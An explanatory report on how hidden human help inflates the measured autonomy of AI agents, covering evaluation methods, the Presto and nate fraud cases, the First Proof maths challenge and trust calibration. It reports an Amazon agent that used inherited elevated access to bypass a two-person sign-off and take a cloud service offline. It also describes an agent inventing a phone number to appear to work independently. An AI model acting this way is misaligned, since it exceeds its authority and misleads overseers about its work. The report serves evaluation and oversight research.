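Suppose T is 80% and a booking-app agent completes 40% of its tasks alone, 45% with approvals, 65% with advice and 90% when the user can also edit its work. The evaluator would report that the agent needs a collaborator, and a practice manager could use this to plan staffing. A manager told only "90% success" would think the agent needed hardly any supervision.

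An agent may need five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level where the evaluator expects it to pass, then reducing the help if it passes and increasing the help if it fails. They only sketch the method and report no trial of it. The CowPilot experiment, which ran the same web tasks with and without a human partner, resembles the first and fourth rounds.

Chance can distort the results of this method. Suppose each round has 20 tasks, the agent must complete 16 to pass, and its true success rate is 75% however much help it gets. It has a 41% chance of passing any single round, an 80% chance of passing at least one of three, and a 93% chance of passing at least one of five. The evaluator would probably conclude that the agent needed a certain amount of help when it had only needed more attempts. Using more tasks, or repeating the deciding round on new ones, would reduce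 this error.

An agent can also pass the first round and earn the highest autonomy level by inventing a phone number instead of asking for one. If the evaluator checks only whether Apple accepted the app, the invention counts as independent work.

### Pricing help in bits

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to quantify human help. They wanted to estimate success rates on tasks so hard that an agent might never complete one during testing. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests the two methods the DeepMind team used.

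The milestone method divides a task into parts that the agent must complete in order. For each part, a human supplies a correct solution to everything before it, and the agent starts from there. The evaluator multiplies the success rates for the parts to estimate the success rate for the whole task. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time at writing a booking app, 90% at uploading it, 10% at connecting the database and 80% at sending a test booking, its estimated success rate is about 6%. Only about eight in 100 ordinary runs would reach the test booking, but with prepared starting points the evaluator can test that part as often as necessary. The human work is disclosed and supplied in every run, so the agent isn't credited with it.

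In the other method, expert best-of-N, the model generates several possible next steps and the evaluator ranks them by the probability the model gives them, highest first. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first step that seems to make progress. Choosing number i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, so choices further down the list count as more help. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.

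Choosing the i-th option also multiplies the estimated chance of unaided success by 1/(i(i + 1)). If the expert takes the first option twice and the fourth option once, the help totals 1 + 1 + 4.3 = 6.3 bits, and the estimated chance is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/20, or 1 in 80.

The formula is flawed because it counts one bit of help at each step, halving the estimated chance of success, even when the model's first option is right. Over 20 steps, a perfect agent would appear to have about one chance in a million of succeeding. Højmark and colleagues compared the method's estimates with measured success rates and found little correlation, with estimates that were consistently too low. Their agents used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are now old, but the flaw in the formula would remain with a newer model.

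The milestone method did better, but its accuracy depended on how success was defined. Højmark and colleagues tested it on ten tasks, first counting a run as successful only if the agent completed every milestone in the prescribed order. The estimates then agreed with the measured rates on all but one task. When they counted any correct final answer, the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on seven of the ten tasks. Agents often reached the answer by another route, so the method underestimated their success rate, which would make an agent with a dangerous capability look safer than it is.

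Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still recommends milestones over a simple pass or fail, because they can reveal gradual improvement. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what it proves when every attempt fails. One of the original tasks had four milestones, and two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided attempts at each one. Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the whole task in one run below 1 in 2,700.

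But someone who wants an agent to succeed can keep trying, and the danger then depends on what each failure costs. Let p be a small chance of passing any one milestone, k the number of milestones, and B the number of attempts, each at a single milestone. The chance of finishing is roughly

Bp^k if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and

(Bp)^k/k! if it keeps the milestones it has passed.

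Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the 40 failures to calculate, with 97.5% confidence, how many attempts the agent could make while the risk of completion stayed at or below 1%. They found that it could make at least 169 if each failure erases all progress, but 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that success rates from the prepared starting points are at least as high as in real use, which the test cannot check.

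A supervisor who never works on the task still switches an agent from the first formula to the second by returning it to its last completed milestone after it fails. A log of interventions might record this only as "restarted".

### How long the repairs would take

Much human help comes after the run, when someone turns an agent's draft into something usable. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 estimated how much of this work coding agents leave for people. METR tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points).

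METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks by hand. None was ready for the project to accept, including the four that had passed every test. All four needed better tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one still had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an attempt acceptable. For the four that had passed, the average was 26 minutes and the minimum was 15.

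If a developer quietly made all these repairs, the project's history would show 15 accepted contributions from an agent that had completed none to the project's standard. The developer would have spent about half the time such tasks take from scratch. That time measures how much the agent had left undone better than the number of repairs does.

METR's reviewers guessed how long the repairs would take by comparing the agent's code with the human version. Nobody made the repairs, and METR calls the results very rough. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, the agent's setup was basic, and far stronger models have appeared since. Still, some later evidence shows the same gap. Kapoor and colleagues cite a March 2026 METR note by Whitfill and colleagues, which found that project maintainers would reject many of the agent-written SWE-bench fixes that pass the automated tests.

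## Cases in which human work was credited to an AI system

The evaluators discussed so far recorded the help they gave, even when they disagreed about how to count it. A company that is raising money or announcing a breakthrough has more reason to leave the help out. US authorities have accused one company, and the founder of another, of selling the work of large human teams as AI. In a mathematics challenge called First Proof, OpenAI publicly described what its staff had done, but it remains unclear how much that help mattered.

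### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, a product that takes drive-through orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, ended its case concerning the company in January 2025 with an order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto stated in five filings that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. The SEC found that the first version of Presto's own technology needed a person for every order:

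1. Software turned the driver's speech into text.
2. The text appeared in front of a worker at another site, for example in the Philippines or India.
3. The worker entered the order into the restaurant's system.
4. Software turned the confirmation into speech and played it to the driver.

In June 2023 Presto began to test a more advanced version at a few restaurants. Workers still entered about 70% of the orders there.

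Presto also told investors that its "non-intervention" rates were above 95%, and it used that term interchangeably with "automated order completion". But Presto counted an intervention only when the restaurant's own staff stepped in, so a worker in the Philippines could enter the whole order and Presto would still report it as automated.

This number is useful to a restaurant owner who wants to free up an employee, because it shows how often that employee has to step in. The owner has little reason to care whether workers abroad help with the orders. But the number is badly misleading for an investor who needs to know whether Presto can serve more restaurants without hiring more workers. One analyst who covered Presto's shares had thought the rates counted only orders completed without any human help, and learned otherwise only from a November 2023 filing.

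The 95% figure was too high even by Presto's own definition. The company later disclosed that restaurants using its own technology averaged 85% and that only some reached 95%. In the earlier notation, S was about 85% while p was zero at most of these restaurants.

It is less clear that the workers were making rescue edits. Presto's engineers had assigned them to enter orders from the start, so they were not repairing a step that the software had missed. But Presto told investors that the software did this step, and by that description the workers were giving it hidden help by taking over every order.

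In October 2022 a Presto executive warned colleagues against using the term "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody supervised the system. In January 2023 another executive objected that Presto was advertising 95% accuracy to investors while "AI is doing NONE of the work". The SEC also found that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for checking the accuracy of its filings, so the executives had no obvious person to take these warnings to.

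Presto corrected its earlier statements only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. In October 2023 it disclosed that people helped to "enter, review, validate and correct" orders, which could mean anything from approving an order to taking it over. In November it said that over 70% of orders needed a person. In December it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the advanced version, and that at most of the others every order needed a person.

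A reader who stopped at the November filing would still have thought the software handled almost a third of all orders. Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?* used the 70% figure to describe the company's reliance on people, and contrasted it with Presto's August claim that the product took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention". Presto made that claim months after the last statement covered by the SEC's order.

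Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop violating the law but imposed no fine, after considering its poor finances and its cooperation. One provision the SEC found Presto had violated, on misleading statements in the sale of shares, requires only negligence, so the SEC did not have to show that anyone meant to deceive. *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025) reports that a venture capital group had bought the company's assets the month before the order. The business kept its staff, customers and Presto Voice.

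Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto, which Presto described as its own. Presto reported completion rates of 95% to 99% for these units, using figures from Hi Auto that it did not check. Its executives understood that people provided some support to Hi Auto's system but did not know how much, so the unaided rate at Presto's largest customer is still unknown.

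### The shopping app nate

The app nate offered to buy things from any online shop with a single tap. A user who had found a pair of sneakers would click "buy", and the app would choose the size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the purchase. People would now call such an app an agent, so this case is closer to the booking-app example than Presto's is.

In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced criminal charges against Albert Saniger, the founder and former CEO of nate (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Prosecutors allege that he told investors nate could "transact online without human intervention", except in "edge cases" where the AI failed. They allege that the automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases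 by hand.

The remark about edge cases disclosed some failures, so an investor who heard it would have expected the AI to fail occasionally and put its success rate, p, somewhere near 100%. If the allegation is true, the statement was false about how often the AI failed, because it failed in nearly every case.

Prosecutors say that nate had a dashboard showing its automation rate, and that Saniger, its founder, restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret and called the data a trade secret. On this account, he concealed an accurate record from investors and most of the staff. The omission in the booking app case was honest, because the supervisor had nowhere to record the pasted address.

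Prosecutors also allege that in late 2021, as the holiday season approached, Saniger had his engineers write bots to handle some of the purchases, although he had told people that nate did not use bots. Such bots would raise a measured automation rate without any improvement in the AI, so that rate can't be used to show how much of the work the AI did.

Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and the law presumes him innocent. The SEC filed a parallel civil complaint. According to DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on “AI washing”* (2025), the authorities allege that the false statements allowed nate to raise about $42 million. It is unclear whether the criminal case has since ended in a plea, verdict or dismissal.

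The Information, a technology news site, claimed in 2022, long before the charges, that nate was using human labour instead of AI (Fortune, 2025). The app's users had little chance of noticing, since their purchases arrived the same way whether a person or software filled in the form.

### Limited supervision in First Proof

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released ten questions from their own research to test whether AI systems could solve such problems "on their own, without an expert in the loop" (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). They had already answered each question with a proof of about five pages or less, but had kept the answers off the internet. They encrypted the answers and released them after giving the public about a week with the questions.

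Before that, they had tried many of the questions on the best public models, which struggled. They deliberately gave each model one attempt at each question, with no follow-up messages, although they expected a conversation to produce better answers. They asked other participants only to "ideally" share a complete transcript, and they set no formal grading scheme.

OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions. In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company put the number of attempts with a high chance of being correct at five or more. It had at first included problem 2 as well, which made six, but withdrew it after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. It described the process as having "limited human supervision", which consisted of the following:

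- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful in an earlier attempt.
- After experts had commented on some proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them.
- Staff passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style.
- For some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts.

By this report's definitions, the first two are hints and the last is choosing among outputs. OpenAI does not report that anyone wrote part of a proof, so nothing on the list is a rescue edit. But some of this help could have made a large difference to the results.

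Choosing the best attempt is the easiest to quantify. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of being correct and the person choosing always recognises a correct proof, the best of three attempts is correct 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³). OpenAI's experts were less reliable, as problem 2 shows, so the real gain would have been smaller. The company doesn't state how many attempts it made on each problem.

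A request to "clarify" can also be substantial help. In the second round of First Proof, expert referees repeatedly found that AI systems wrote out the routine parts of a proof in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest step. When an expert asks for more detail on that step, the request reveals where the argument is weakest. If the model then supplies the missing reasoning, it has done the mathematics itself, but it might never have returned to that step without the expert's request.

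The model was also still being trained during the test. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said that it solved problems 9 and 10 first and at least three more as training continued. The five solutions therefore come from several versions of the model, so five out of ten isn't the success rate of any single version.

OpenAI called the process a fast sprint and acknowledged that it fell short of a properly controlled evaluation. It later added an appendix of prompts and examples that "aim to simulate" what its staff had typed. The appendix shows what kind of help the model received, but because it isn't a transcript, readers can't use it to count the hints behind a particular proof. OpenAI was more systematic in its September report on research tasks, which gave the share of successes that had involved an intervention.

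Critics have argued that this kind of help broke the rules. The journalist Howlett, quoted in the introduction to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a guest post by First Proof organiser Kolda, wrote that the rules "disallow human mathematical input or prodding". He added that several entries seemed to come from week-long conversations that mathematicians had checked. The organisers' paper reads more like an invitation to experiment, and they later wrote that they "did not enforce rules" for how people should engage with the problems. Both accounts can be true if the organisers expected the AI systems to work autonomously but had no way to check whether they did.

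It is also debatable whether OpenAI's hints were mathematical input. In the company's favour, the strategies staff suggested were ones the model had already tried. But choosing which of several approaches deserves another week requires mathematical judgement, and it is much of what a good doctoral supervisor contributes.

Google DeepMind claimed that its system, Aletheia, produced six solutions with no human mathematical input. Such counts can depend on which attempt a reader looks at. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two of Aletheia's proofs for problem 7 and treats one as valid and the other as invalid because of a well-hidden error. Anyone who credits Aletheia with problem 7 because of the valid proof is also choosing among its outputs after the fact.

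The same study used the faulty proof to test an AI agent that checks mathematics. The researchers first removed a second argument that depended on the error and added an assumption that specialists would take for granted, so that neither issue would distract the agent. They disclosed these edits, which count as setup rather than rescue, but the agent's result on the edited proof doesn't show how it would have done on the original.

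### A second round with nobody at the keyboard

For the second round, the organisers decided they had to run every test themselves to be sure about prompts and human help. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) required each system to solve ten new problems within 24 hours, with no interaction after it received them. Each system had to use publicly available models, and its developers had to let the organisers publish all its outputs, logs and code.

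The organisers started each system on a fresh rented computer that only the organisers' own operator could reach from outside. When the run ended, they collected the files and shut the computer down, so developers could not suggest a strategy halfway through. The organisers call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed" in this round and "not verified" in the first.

About 30 specialists then graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions.

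| System | Proofs that passed | Cost | Reported faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 | No answer to problem 6 after repeated server errors |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 | None |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | $117 | Answer to problem 6 came from a separate retry |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 (estimated) | Signs of timeouts or similar faults in at least four calls |

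Together the systems solved seven of the ten problems. *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*, a commentary on the new rules, had argued that current models rely heavily on memorisation, brute-force search and human steering, and that success under these conditions would be "a genuinely historic milestone". ChatGPT then produced passing proofs for five problems with one standard prompt per problem and no steering, which is decent evidence that a model can do some research-level proofs alone.

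This doesn't show how much the human help improved the results in February. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system scored six or seven in June, and that the companies' "opaque, internal efforts" in the first round were far better than their public models. Those efforts had newer models, more attempts and human help, and the two rounds used different problems and grading, so nobody can separate the effect of the help from the other factors.

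Even in this round, people had to decide how to treat technical faults. ChatGPT's answer to problem 6 came from a retry, and the referees found it essentially flawless. ProofCouncil, which relies mainly on the same model, produced no answer to that problem and got no credit, although the organisers thought it would plausibly have earned the top grade. If both failures had stood, the score would have been six to four. If ProofCouncil had also produced a passing answer, the score would have been seven to five. The organisers published all this, so readers can choose which count to use, as they can with the crash in the App Store experiment.

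The organisers also fixed small formatting errors that stopped a document from compiling. A proof with a mathematical error could still pass if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone having to check the correction. Many of the minor revisions concerned missing citations or poor writing rather than mathematics. Counting only the essentially flawless proofs would reduce the number of solved problems from seven to three.

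Two proofs of problem 10 needed major revisions and did not pass. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair ProofCouncil's proof. If a mathematician had made those repairs and presented the result as the system's own work, problem 10 would have looked like an eighth solved problem.

Problem 2 shows that a system can be credited with human work even if it receives no help during a run. Richard Schwartz, who set the problem, had recently published a proof of a closely related conjecture that had been open for almost 50 years. He estimated that a good graduate student who knew his solution could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it by adapting his argument. Two of them never cited his paper, and one followed parts of it line by line, including the labels on the diagram. A log of human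 interventions would correctly be empty for all three runs, but it wouldn't show where the main idea came from.

The organisers planned a third round for August to October 2026. In the meantime, they invited the public to try a few separate problems with any AI system. They asked participants for a complete transcript that fully specified the human involvement, but did not plan to verify that the AI systems had worked autonomously.

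### How common hidden edits are

We can't estimate from these cases how often people hide human help. The cases came to light because the SEC opened an investigation, someone talked to a reporter, or a company described its own process, so they leave out any help that stayed hidden. If half of all companies that pass off human work as AI eventually face charges or an official order, the two here that did would suggest about four such companies in total; if one in a hundred does, they would suggest about 200. The record contains no evidence about which rate is closer.

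The two companies are also unlikely to be typical. Hundreds of call-centre contractors need wages, managers and training, and any of them may mention the job to a friend. A supervisor who pastes in a database address leaves no such evidence. Regulators also tend to notice when investors lose money, but a misleading entry in a weekly report rarely loses anyone enough money to prompt an investigation. For these reasons, and because of the motives and missing records described earlier, small edits could be far more common than frauds of this size, but no one has counted them.

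## What hidden help does to later trust

A supervisor's two-minute fix rarely does damage the same day, but it can months later, when a manager uses the record to decide how closely people need to watch the agent.

Suppose the team behind the dental booking page now builds such pages for many clients, and a supervisor checks each one before it goes live. A check costs $20 of the supervisor's time, and a broken page that reaches a client costs $100 to fix. If checks catch every fault, they save money when more than one page in five is broken. So the manager decides to stop checking once the agent's estimated success rate passes 80%.

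The weekly reports list 20 runs, 18 of them "completed by the agent". The manager has no prior opinion of the agent and treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After s successes in n runs, the estimated chance that the next run succeeds is then:

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, an agent's estimated chance of success is its successes plus one, divided by its runs plus two. With 18 successes in 20 runs, the estimate is 19/22, or 0.86, and the checks stop. But in six of the 18, the supervisor had quietly entered a missing database address. The agent failed those six runs, and counting them as failures lowers the estimate to 13/22, or 0.59.

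| | Reports as written | Six rescues counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 20 runs | 18 | 12 |
| Estimated success rate | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Probability that the true rate is above 0.8 | 82% | 1.4% |
| Broken pages expected in the next 30 | 4 | 12 |
| Expected cost per page without checks | $14 | $41 |
| What the rule recommends | Stop checking | Keep checking |

The agent and the supervisor produced those 18 working pages together. The manager's arithmetic is correct and the rule is sensible, but the manager has now removed the supervisor and still expects the same results.

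People can make a similar mistake when they give the agent harder work. If a new job amounts to two of the old ones in a row, with independent risks of failure, someone relying on the reports would expect the agent to finish it about 75% of the time. The corrected figure is about 35%.

The manager could discover the error fairly soon. If the unchecked agent succeeds 60% of the time and every failure gets reported, the estimate drops below 0.8 after about eight more runs, around three of which will have produced broken pages. (It stays above 0.65 for more than 90 runs because the six mislabelled successes remain in the tally.) But the dentist's patients are now the first to see a broken booking page. They don't know that an agent built it or that a supervisor used to check it, and many will phone the practice instead.

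Some of the incidents Wang and colleagues collected followed part of this path: supervision lapsed while the system was still performing as expected, or the harm reached people who had never used the agent. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems. It took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. Wang and colleagues don't connect the outage to hidden repairs, but the customers who lost the service were in the same position as the dentist's patients.

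### Trust that matches the agent

Research on how people rely on machines has terms for what went wrong for the manager. *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See's review of that research, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. For example, a manager can trust an agent but still keep the checks because a contract requires them.

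Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Hidden edits also harm two other properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how well trust distinguishes between different levels of ability. It suffers when human help makes a weak agent look almost as good as a strong one, as in the CowPilot experiment. Specificity is how closely trust follows an agent's ability at particular functions, or changes in that ability over time. The booking agent writes good pages but often forgets the database address. A manager who knew that could check only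 the settings panel, which might take one minute instead of twenty. The reports don't show the failures or the weak step, so the manager can only trust or distrust the whole agent.

People who never work with an agent base their trust on its reputation. Lee and See describe how reputation and gossip shape trust between people who have had no direct contact, and suggest that trust in automation may work similarly. A second team that hears "the agent does booking pages by itself" adopts the manager's overestimate but, unlike the manager, has no reports to examine.

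Attention to a check can fade even if nobody decides to remove it. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system too little and so miss its failures. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that it occurs when people have several tasks and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A supervisor who only has to watch one agent is therefore at less risk than one who watches ten while doing other work.

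An experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which Lee and See describe, suggests that picking suspicious supervisors is not the answer. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to trust automation, then had them watch for failures in automation of constant reliability. The more trusting people caught 53.4% of the failures and the less trusting 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do. The experiment dates from 1993 and did not involve AI agents, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many of an agent's failures a supervisor would miss today.

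### Nurses who fixed the problem and moved on

Hospitals provide the closest evidence on what happens when capable people fix problems and tell nobody. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) reports on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals. Of the 194 failures recorded, 28 were errors, such as a patient's diet entered wrongly in the computer, and 166 were problems that blocked a nurse's work, such as missing medication or broken equipment.

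For 93% of the problems, the nurses did only what they needed to do to continue caring for the patient. They didn't tell anyone what had happened or look for the cause. The researchers would have counted any action that drew attention to the problem as doing more.

A night nurse ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit, including several sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen, and whoever was responsible for the supply didn't find out about the shortage. Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift coping with such failures.

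Tucker and Edmondson found the nurses dedicated and skilled, and they think some of those qualities kept problems hidden. Seven of the nine nurses they asked felt gratified when they worked around an obstacle. In the interviews, 70% said their manager expected them to handle daily disruptions alone, and one predicted that a manager who heard about a small problem would reply, "Solve it yourself." Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that there was "no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures". The article adds that the most experienced nurses were especially deft at such fixes, so they may have hidden the most problems.

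This closely resembles the case of a supervisor with a database address. In both cases a competent person makes a small repair, feels good about it and has little reason to report it, and the manager takes the silence to mean that all is well. Tucker and Edmondson warn that when managers hear of no failures, the more likely reason is that they are not present or receptive enough to hear about them.

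The hospital analogy is weaker when it comes to later trust. The study supports the claim that repairs go unreported, but not that unreported repairs cause overtrust, because it did not measure what managers believed about their supply systems. Hospitals also don't give a supply system harder work when it seems reliable, as supervisors may do with an agent. Nurses had patients waiting, while many supervisors of agents could spare ten seconds to write a note. An agent also leaves a transcript, so an investigator can sometimes reconstruct a repair that would have left no trace on a hospital ward.

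The 93% isn't an estimate of how many rescue edits stay hidden, either, because the sample doesn't represent hospitals in general, let alone software teams. One hospital accounted for a third of the observation time, and the researchers chose the other eight for their reputation for excellent nursing, though that choice also makes it hard to blame the silence on bad hospitals.

### How people supervise agents now

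There is better evidence on how supervision changes as people gain experience with an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including Claude Code sessions. By default, the user must approve each action the agent takes. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

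Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way.

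The figures fit that reading but don't establish it. People who found the agent unreliable may have quit before session 750, which would raise the automatic-approval rate among those who stayed. The 9% interruption rate also doesn't show whether users interrupted at the right moments, because nobody counted the failures they let through.

The reasons for interrupting are more relevant to rescue edits. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 7%, the user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing or deploying the code, and in another 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. These last two categories don't distinguish users who were doing their planned share of the work from any who were finishing something the agent would have got wrong.

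A Claude Code user who repairs the agent's work knows about the repair when deciding whether to turn on automatic approval. Hidden edits mislead people who don't know about them, such as the user's manager. The study doesn't show how those people form their trust, but it does show that harder work tends to get less supervision per action. Among agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

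Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are more pessimistic. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), they argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision needs. In what they call approval fatigue, people who must approve one prompt after another stop reading them closely. People who no longer do the work lose track of its current state, and eventually lose the skill to take over. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for its failure. Exposure to these effects is high, since Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

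*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new experiment, and part of its evidence comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The paper responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan unfolds. This difference is real but doesn't rule out adaptation, and the rise in interruptions as users gain experience is some evidence that they do adapt.

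Their argument also applies to the booking-page team. The supervisor who enters the database address every week is the only person who still knows where the agent fails. No report contains this knowledge, so when the manager reassigns the supervisor, whoever next has to deal with a broken page must work out the problem from scratch.

Organisations can test whether supervisors are still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them, and watching for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data for other purposes, such as judging the supervisor's performance. A supervisor who fears that will have another reason to fix the agent's errors without telling anyone.

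### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied whether people learn that a human repaired an AI system's work and then measured how much they rely on the system. Tan and colleagues edited code with and without a message, but they sent the message to the agent, not to anyone judging it. The claim that hidden repair leads to overtrust therefore rests on the arithmetic above, older studies of automation and the hospital analogy.

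Such an experiment would be easy to design. Three groups could read the same 20 run reports, 18 of which ended with a working page. One group would learn which six of those 18 pages the supervisor had repaired, another would learn only that six had needed repair, and the third would learn nothing about the repairs. Everyone would then decide whether to pay for a check on each of the next 30 pages. Comparing the two informed groups would help show whether people use the details or just the number. Both would presumably buy more checks than the uninformed group, but it's harder to predict whether they would buy too many.

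### Trusting too little after the agent improves

A supervisor who knows about every rescue can make the opposite mistake and trust the agent too little. Suppose the tally is 12 unaided successes in 20 runs when a new model that succeeds 95% of the time replaces the old one. If the new model succeeds in 19 of its first 20 runs, the combined tally is 31 out of 40, which gives an estimate of 0.76, compared with 0.91 from the new runs alone. At 0.76, under the rule, the supervisor should still check every page.

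The team spends $20 checking each page to avoid an expected loss of $5, so it wastes $15 a page. In the first example, stopping the checks too early wasted $21 a page. The two errors cost about the same here, but overtrust would be far worse if a broken page could injure someone.

The supervisor can avoid most of this by recording which version of the agent produced each run and giving older versions less weight. If the old runs count half, the estimate rises to 26/32, or 0.81, and the checks can stop. But if the new version is no better, the team throws away good evidence by discounting the old runs.

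A supervisor's habit of stepping in early is harder to correct. If the supervisor always enters the database address before the agent reaches that step, no run can show that the new model would have entered it on its own. Even a complete record of interventions would make the agent look as dependent as before.

Anthropic believes that something like this is already common. It describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. In one comparison, it sets METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours against the fact that only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasts longer than 42 minutes. As Anthropic says, the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a human would need and the other measures how long the agent runs. Repairs that users make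 in their own editors between turns would also probably not be counted as interruptions, and to that extent the agent would look readier for autonomy than it is.

The most direct way to find out how the agent performs without help is to leave some low-stakes runs alone. The supervisor could pick one booking page in five at random, let the agent finish or fail on its own, record the result, and then repair the page before it goes live.

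## What an agent learns from runs that a human repaired

Developers often train the next version of an agent on records of earlier runs, so a hidden rescue edit can change the agent itself as well as people's opinion of it. One main method is imitation learning, which adjusts the model until it predicts the steps in recorded runs. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the agent makes its own attempts, each outcome receives a reward, and training makes the steps that led to high rewards more likely.

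### Copying a run with a missing step

The booking agent described earlier had 70 reported successes in 100 runs, but only 40 were unaided. If every failure came from omitting the database address, and the developer trains a new version on the 70 reported successes alone, 30 of those transcripts (43%) go from an upload with no database straight to a finished product. These examples train the model to skip the settings panel. A new version that copied this mixture exactly would omit the address 43% of the time. If the developer had kept only the 40 unaided successes, every example would have included the step.

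The new version still beats the old one, and further rounds would improve it more. In this simple model, each round multiplies the odds of unaided success by 1/r, where r is the rescue rate. At r = 0.5 the odds double each time, so the unaided rate climbs from 40% to 57%, 73% and 84%. At r = 1, when supervisors repair every failure, the odds never change. They would report 100% success in every round while the agent kept forgetting the address in 60% of its runs. Real models don't copy proportions this neatly, so the numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

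A record can also list a human's step as the agent's, as when an agent commits a file that a developer has corrected. Copying that step may help, since it is usually right, but it becomes a problem when the human knew something the agent didn't. If a supervisor found an address in a browser tab that the agent never opened, the transcript contains a correct address with no earlier source. A model trained on enough of these runs may learn to write something that only looks like an address. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) accounts for this gap in its equations for robot learning, in which the human expert acts on the full state of the world and the learner acts only on what it can observe.

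Developers can avoid teaching a model to produce the human's part of a run if they know which part that is. *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (2025) describes training a language model to ask users for missing information. The researchers left the users' replies out of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so the model read the replies without learning to write them. The same method would work for a database address that a human pasted into a run, but only if the record shows that a human added it.

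### When stopping pays as well as trying

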